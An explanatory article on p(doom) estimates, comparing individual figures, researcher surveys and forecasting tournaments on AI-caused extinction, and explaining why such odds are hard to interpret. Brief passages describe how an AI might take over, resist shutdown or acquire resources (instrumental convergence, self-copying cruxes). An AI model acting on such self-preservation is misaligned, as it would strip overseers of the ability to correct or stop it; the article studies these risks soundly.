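# Can anyone predict whether AI research will end in human extinction?

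## What is being asked when someone asks for the odds?

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. Each p(doom) is a personal estimate of how likely that disaster is. Company heads, academics, forecasters and members of the public have given estimates ranging from almost zero to almost one. AI researchers had shared such estimates for years before a resignation in September 2026 brought them into the news.

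On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in making a model, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. About an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

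A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" that could come in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Three people who thought they agreed had named three different deadlines, and Marks had also widened the event. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he did not know his own probability for "literal extinction", though he thought humanity would need luck to come through safely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many readers presumably took the 10% as they would a risk figure from an airline. Inside a lab, Axios explains, the same 10% can stand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

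### The figures, and what they are figures for

Older estimates resurfaced the same week. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected several, including those of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given more than one estimate. Fortune reported one from 2025, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes one from the BBC, and *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays one from an interview with the Guardian. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, joined OpenAI's board in September. He gave his estimates in November as a private citizen, first in a Toronto lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), then a week later in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel,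 2026).

| Who | Stated chance | Of what | Within what time | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None given | Undated | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | None given | Undated | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 2025 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes over | None given | 2025 | Fortune |
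| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Extinction | Ten years | September 2026 | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | The coming decades | October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | September 2026 | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years, if development goes as fast as possible | November 2026 | Wells |
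| Paul Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | November 2026 | Patel |
| Yann LeCun | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | None given | April 2026 | Scribner |

Half the estimates in the table have no deadline, and the events they cover range from the death of every human to things going very badly. Much of the apparent spread between the estimates comes from people answering different questions.

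*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but humanity permanently loses the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while living in comfort. Forecasting studies also ask about a milder event, global catastrophe, which they define as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets a similar threshold, with roughly a tenth of the world's population affected and recovery still possible. The main forecasting tournament departs from the literal meaning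 of extinction by counting any population below 5,000 as extinct.

Extinction is by far the hardest of these outcomes to bring about. People live in scattered places and very different circumstances, so, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail. A person can therefore think a takeover is likely and extinction unlikely without contradiction.

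Christiano's figures are about disempowerment. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. Even if nobody died, he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination. Wells ran the story under a line saying that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano's 50/50 estimate was for a takeover, though he had given some basis for that line by telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

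Hinton has given the same odds for two different events. In 2025 he put the chance that AI takes control at 10–20%, and by October 2026 he was using that figure for the chance that AI drives humanity extinct. The most likely explanation is that he never meant the figures to be compared this closely, but his fears may have grown, or he may think a takeover would nearly always end in extinction. He called the figure a "wild guess" in 2025. In October 2026, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that it was based on neither science nor research, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything. He wanted people to grasp that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

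The odds depend on the time span as much as on the event. Suppose Hubinger's 10% held for each decade from 2026 to 2100. The chance of surviving the whole period would be 0.9 to the power of 7.4, or about 46%, so the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54%. But the danger may not be spread evenly. Someone who thinks it falls almost entirely in the few years when AI first overtakes people could say 10% by 2036 and barely more than 10% by 2100. No one can convert a figure for one period into a figure for another without knowing how the speaker thinks the danger is spread over time.

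The odds also depend on the conditions assumed. Christiano's two statements are compatible, even though a 10% risk in each of three years adds up to only about 27%, because his coin flip assumes that development continues as fast as possible. He hopes that governments will slow it down, and in the Patel interview he put even the one-year risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. He also told the Toronto audience that much of the three-year risk lies in the later part of the period.

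People easily drop the conditions from an estimate when they repeat it. On a podcast in 2023, Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and, separately, a chance closer to 50/50 of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* included the 50% but not the condition that AI had reached human level.

The arithmetic behind such conditions is short. If only advanced AI could cause the disaster, then

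P(doom) = P(advanced AI is built) × P(doom, given that it is built).

Two people can both have a p(doom) of 10% and disagree about how dangerous it would be to build superintelligence. One is certain that it is coming and thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone ever builds it and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The second person therefore considers building it five times as dangerous as the first does.

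Some disagreement remains even after the questions are sorted out. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hubinger gives more than 10% to a far worse event on a shorter deadline. Extinction within a short period is also a global catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give it the higher probability. These two views therefore conflict however the terms are defined. Surveys at least reduce the confusion over wording, because they put one fixed question to many people and report the middle answer.

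### What kind of number it is

A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain tomorrow has usually based the figure on how often it rained on past days with similar pressure, humidity and wind. If it rained on about 30 of every 100 such days, that share is a frequency, and the set of similar past days is its reference class. The forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it rains on about 30 of the next 100 days with a 30% forecast and on about 70 of the next 100 with a 70% forecast. The public can check this afterwards, but only over a long run of forecasts with known outcomes, because one wet day after a 30% forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

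A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something. Such numbers still have to follow the rules of probability. For example, a person's figure for extinction can't be higher than their figure for global catastrophe, because extinction is one kind of global catastrophe. A subjective probability can also rest on a lot of evidence, as when a doctor's hunch about a patient draws on thousands of earlier patients. But people estimating the odds of human extinction have no earlier cases to draw on, and there won't be a series of later cases to check their estimates against.

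Past cases do little to settle the odds, because the estimate depends on which cases AI is compared with. Someone who compares it with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, will arrive at a number near zero. Hinton prefers a comparison that yields a high number. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he said in Toronto that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither class contains the case in question. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton acknowledged on the BBC in September that the odds are hard to estimate because society has never before faced a technology that may soon be cleverer than people. In the same interview he said he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less.

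A worse problem is that extinction forecasts are hard to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades testing expert predictions. His method, as Harford summarises it, was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. If Hubinger's event happens, nobody will be left to mark his forecast right. If it does not, people in September 2036 will know only that humanity survived ten years, which someone who said 10% expected with a probability of 0.90 and someone who said 1% expected with a probability of 0.99. A judge who began with no preference between the two would end up favouring the 1% forecaster by only about 52 to 48. Pooling a thousand experts' forecasts would not help much, because they all concern the same single outcome. Whatever the true risk was, anyone alive to check the record will see no extinction, so the people who gave high numbers will look too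 gloomy. A forecast without a deadline, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99%, has no date on which it could be scored.

Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, because people would survive to count them and might learn something about larger ones. A good record of forecasting accidents that kill a thousand people would be evidence of skill. But people would again have to judge how far that skill applies to forecasting extinction, and some critics doubt that a probability means anything if nobody can check it.

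Engineers do sometimes estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. The designer of a new type of bridge can calculate what load would break it, because the designer knows what each part does. A modern AI model is not assembled from parts with known functions. Its makers start with a neural network, which is a collection of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fixed recipe for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next word. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* traces this idea to Hinton's work in 1986. At first the numbers are random, so the guesses are worthless. A training program compares each guess with the word that actually came next, works out whether nudging each number up or down would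 have improved the guess, and nudges it that way. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages adjust the same numbers towards answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, whom Grey and Segerie quote, called the product a "huge pile of math". People write the training program, but the model it produces contains no line of code stating what the model will try to do, so an engineer cannot calculate the chance of disaster from the design.

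## What odds have experts and forecasters given?

No one can calculate the odds of extinction from a model's design, so several teams have collected estimates from people who might know more than most. In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median (the middle answer when all are ranked by size) of the estimates collected by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley.

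### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they believe this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the answers are best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

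All respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about extinction, which did not include that assumption.

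| What the respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction, or disempowerment that is as permanent and severe | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes either of these | 661 | 10% | 51% |
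| AI advances cause either of these within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

None of these questions is about extinction alone. Someone who expects AI to permanently take power from people, but not to kill them all, could honestly have answered 50% to any of the last three. The headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the respondents' answers.

The median doubles, from 5% to 10%, when the question mentions losing control of AI, but much of that difference is probably due to rounding. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. If 47% of a group say 10% or more, the median is 5%, and if 51% do, it is 10%. It is also odd that the question about losing control has the higher median, because that is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general.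 But different people answered the two questions, and with groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points in the share saying 10% or more would occur by chance roughly one time in ten even if the wording had no effect.

The mean answers suggest more clearly that the format matters. The mean was 16.2% on the plain question about AI advances, but 9% on the question with five outcomes, even though that question told respondents to assume that machines surpass people at everything. That assumption should raise the estimate, since it rules out the possibility that nobody ever builds such machines. Less capable AI could also cause a catastrophe of this kind, but that seems unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation may be that dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people of the ways things could turn out well or middling.

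The mean answer to the plain question (16.2%) is much higher than the median (5%) because a minority gave very high estimates. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Other ways of averaging can give different results, and the spread is easy to miss in any of them. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

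AI Impacts had asked the question with five outcomes before, in 2016 and 2022, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% each time. A separate team that surveyed AI researchers in 2019 got 2%. The AI Impacts median may have stayed at 5% because opinion in the field was stable, or because people tend to choose 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance did fall, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Respondents in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, while those in 2023 gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047.

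### Who answered, and who declined

AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 15% of them replied. The survey alone can't rule out that those who didn't reply see less risk, in which case the median for the whole field would be lower than the one reported. To reduce this possible bias, Grace and colleagues offered $50 for taking part and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on extinction would have no special reason to reply. Some recipients will still have known that the survey would ask about extinction, because the emails linked to the earlier surveys.

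They also compared a sample of people who had replied with a sample who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Neither imbalance seems to have changed the result much. Industry and academic respondents had the same median, 5%, and 59% of highly cited respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents. The comparison cannot show whether highly cited people who did not reply hold the same views as those who did.

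Other differences between groups were larger. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America and Europe. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues leave open whether thinking about the subject leads people to see more danger or people who already see danger spend more time thinking about it. Only about a tenth of the respondents said they had given it "a great deal" of thought, which suggests that activists didn't swamp the survey, but also that the 5% median may not reflect long study.

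Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected especially to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought people could use almost any answer to such questions to support alarming conclusions. His complaint is fair for the question with five outcomes but weaker for the other three, which anyone who doubts that such machines are possible could have answered with a zero. Still, when sceptics decline for Dietterich's reason, the remaining respondents are a little more worried than the field as a whole.

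Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions don't specify how AI would kill everyone, what the AI could do, or when. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from organisations tied to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that her colleagues' opinions vary more than people think and that she has written at length on the counterarguments to extinction from AI.

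Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and nobody had asked them to justify their numbers. AI Impacts estimated that the typical respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, which had questions on topics ranging from folding laundry to human extinction.

Grace and colleagues warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth, since the respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. Their best evidence is how much the forecasts depended on wording. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, yet the forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. If swapping "task" for "occupation" can move an answer by 69 years,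 the difference between 5% and 10% should carry little weight.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In 2023 only 35% of the AI Impacts respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted that far in three years, but the questions differ and the samples may too. Researchers could also want to slow down at almost any p(doom), since even a 1% risk of extinction could reasonably seem far too high.

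### The worry that comes first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking researchers for a probability is the wrong approach, because it treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

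The small share partly depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting most of them by hand and acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgement. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0% of the answers, although many people who fear losing control of AI fear it because of what it might lead to. Advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were also counted separately. Adding these four categories to the original share gives 12%, and the true total is probably lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. Even at 12%, about seven in eight researchers gave answers outside all five categories.

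Karanam sees the result as a corrective to talk of extinction. It does correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they consider possible. A driver may worry most about the cost of repairs and still accept some chance of dying on the road. When Grace and colleagues asked the AI Impacts respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved, misinformation came first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern, yet the median respondent gave extinction or something like it at least a 5% chance. The London figure of 3.4% and the Berkeley figure of 5% could therefore both come from the same people.

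Selection bias is at least as much of a problem here as in the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to about 4% of the invitations. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations. Answers also varied with beliefs about the technology's future. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The team did not define AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.

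### The people who worry most

Those who work full time on the dangers of AI give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from the field answered a survey at the Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI, which usually includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, was 25%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest matched the median answer AI researchers gave in 2023.

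This is weak evidence of the true risk because people's p(doom) affects whether they end up at such a summit. Few people who put the risk at one in a thousand would devote a career to it, and the organisers would have had little reason to invite those who did. A group chosen in this way would report high odds whether the true risk was high or low. The participants might also have influenced one another, since the organisers circulated memos on AI risk around the same time. In a discussion under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one of the people involved conceded that the memos had probably swayed some attendees but thought that many had filled in the survey before reading them. The range is more informative than the median because it shows that people who have read the same papers, and in many cases know each other, still gave estimates that differ by up to a factor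 of 19.

Selection also works in the other direction, because a researcher who has never encountered the arguments for extinction has little reason to worry about them. Severin Field tested how common this unfamiliarity is in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds of them were academic researchers, a sixth worked in industry, and about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that paid for the study.

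One of the terms Field tested them on was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goal. Suppose one AI system has the goal of running a factory and another has the goal of proving theorems. Neither can succeed if someone switches it off, and both would do better with more money and computers. So both have a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, though nobody gave them either aim. Much of the case for expecting extinction rests on this idea, since it explains how an AI system could become dangerous without malice. Only 21% of the respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

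Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and the answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and they expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge even if no one intends them to. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought it would always be possible to turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

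Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, with people who are already worried seeking out the research. 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, so many had picked up the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

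Field's own experiment also counts against the suggestion. After recording the respondents' opinions, Field randomly assigned each of them one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The respondents then rated the same statements again. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the choice of text made no clear difference. Reading for less than five minutes is a weak test of whether learning changes minds, but the result does suggest that a single introductory essay isn't enough to bring the two camps together.

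### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In an earlier, longer test, from June to October 2022, Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chances of various disasters by 2100. About half were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments. Most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and a few studied existential risk in general.

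The participants first worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning. The participants wrote out their arguments and could revise their forecasts as they went. The process took months, while the AI Impacts survey took minutes, so it partly addresses Dietterich's complaint that nobody has to defend their answers.

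The organisers could reward accuracy on questions about the next few years by waiting for the results, but they could not do this for questions about 2100. Instead they asked participants to predict the answers of the other superforecasters and experts, and rewarded those who came closest. The idea behind this method, called reciprocal scoring, is that someone who expects the others to weigh the evidence carefully can best predict their answers by doing the same. It gives people a reason to make an effort and to listen. But it rewards agreement with the group rather than accuracy, so participants who predict a shared mistake are still rewarded.

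Grace and colleagues set out the median estimates that each group gave for human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Experts on nuclear or biological threats | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The intervals show how much each median might have changed if the organisers had recruited different but similar people. They are not ranges for the risk itself, so a narrow interval means only that a group's median is estimated precisely. The AI experts' interval is wide because there were few of them, and its lower end overlaps with the top of the superforecasters' interval. The tournament therefore leaves little doubt that the superforecasters'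 median is below 1%, but the median for AI experts as a group remains uncertain.

Both groups gave higher odds for a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median odds of such a catastrophe being caused by AI were about 2% among the superforecasters and 12% among the AI experts. These experts' 3% for extinction excludes disempowerment, while the AI Impacts respondents' 5% includes cases where humanity is disempowered but everybody lives, so the two estimates may be closer than they look.

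Months of argument barely moved the two sides towards each other, even with money at stake. People who reason well from shared evidence should move closer when they learn that equally careful people disagree with them. Each side did have some grounds for keeping its view. The superforecasters could point to their record, though they had earned it on questions that resolve within a year or two. The experts knew the subject better, but most had chosen it before they joined the tournament. Nobody knows whether a forecasting record or subject knowledge is the better qualification for estimating the chance of an unprecedented event 78 years away. The estimates are also out of date, because the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress.

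### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why debate had not resolved the disagreement about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about it. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The two groups spent weeks reading, talking and forecasting together, but neither changed its forecasts much.

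Both groups gave a roughly 90% chance that AI will outdo people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, so doubt about AI's power does not explain their disagreement. They also seemed to understand each other's arguments. They disagreed about how quickly things would change once such systems arrived, whether AI systems would develop harmful goals, and whether people would notice the danger and respond in time. Their estimates for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how fast AI's effects would arrive.

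The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics tended to begin with how rarely anything has threatened the whole species and how slowly the world usually changes, and they wanted strong evidence before expecting anything very different. The worried participants began with the arrival of something more capable than people, and they thought the burden of proof was on those who expect it to go well. No single fact about AI would settle which starting point is right.

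The most practical part of the exercise was a search for cruxes. In this setting a crux is a question that will have an answer by 2030 and whose answer would change people's estimates for 2100. For each candidate the participants stated how likely they thought a "yes" was, and what their p(doom) would become after a "yes" and after a "no". The three numbers have to fit together:

p(doom) now = P(yes) × p(doom after yes) + P(no) × p(doom after no)

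Someone with a p(doom) of 20% might think a crux question has a 25% chance of being answered "yes". If a "yes" would raise their estimate to 32%, a "no" must lower it to 16%, because 0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 16 = 20. A crux is useful if its answer is uncertain and would shift estimates a lot.

One of the best questions they found was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Judging by the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. This may be the most discouraging result in the literature, because people on both sides expected to go on disagreeing after seeing the evidence they had picked out as most relevant. But the result rests on only 22 people, and they may have misjudged how they would react to an event that hadn't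 happened yet.

### Catastrophe by scenario

More recent studies have tended to ask about catastrophe, and their results depend heavily on how bad an event has to be to count as one. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that two research groups at MIT published in June 2026. The groups asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 categories of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

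These ratings sound far more alarming than anything from the tournament, but the researchers used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. An event counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Someone could agree with every rating and still have a p(doom) of almost zero, because a million people are about 0.01% of humanity and a wave of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

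The Forecasting Research Institute periodically surveys a group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

In the version of the scenarios described in *Introducing LEAP*, from 2025, slow progress means that by 2030 AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything. Rapid progress means that by then it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and comes up with new cures for cancer by itself. Giving odds for each scenario separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous a given speed would be, while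 a single p(doom) combines them. Someone who thinks the slow and rapid scenarios are equally likely, and rules out anything in between, would average the panel's two figures to get 6%.

Combining them properly requires knowing how likely the panel thinks each scenario is. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected its text after a reader objected that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the best description of events. The two figures can differ, because an expert who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate, and that nearly all colleagues will recognise it as moderate, might still expect a few of them to call it rapid.

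The institute says the scenarios only partly show how much of the fivefold difference between 2% and 10% is due to speed. A world in which AI progresses rapidly is likely to differ from a slow one in other ways, such as how hard companies and governments are racing, and some of the extra risk may come from those differences, so deliberately slowing AI down would not necessarily bring the 10% down to 2%.

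Even the higher figure is well below what some people inside the AI companies believe. Evan Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction within ten years, whereas the panel gave 10% for a global catastrophe by the end of the century, assuming rapid progress. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same kind of catastrophe with no assumption about speed. The newer panel therefore seems, if anything, slightly less worried, after four years in which AI advanced faster than most forecasters had expected. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people.

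## How well have experts predicted AI research so far?

The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked both short-range and long-range questions, partly to find out whether people's accuracy about the next few years is related to their estimates of the risk by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the participants' forecasts.

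Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, sooner than they had expected, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. AI also did better than they had expected on three benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

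| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Chance superforecasters gave it in 2022 | Chance experts gave it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply roughly a 1-in-30,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures a 1-in-500 chance. But the results are closely related, because they all depend on how fast language models improve, so it is fairer to say the participants made one large mistake than four.

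They were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Superforecasters and experts scored about equally well across all the questions. The institute also tested two rules that need no knowledge of the subject, which are to predict that nothing will change and to predict that the current trend will continue. Individual participants failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster using the no-change rule would also be right about human extinction every year until it happened.

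The median forecast did better than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats five sixths of the field. Some people guess too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel in the median. But the median did not beat the trend rule, and it cannot correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, as with the Olympiad.

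Participants' accuracy on short-range questions showed no correlation with their beliefs about long-range risk. This matters because nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and the obvious alternative is to trust people who do well on questions that can be scored. If the most accurate quarter of the participants had clustered around 0.1%, or around 10%, that would have been a reason to prefer their figure, but they included people with both low and high estimates.

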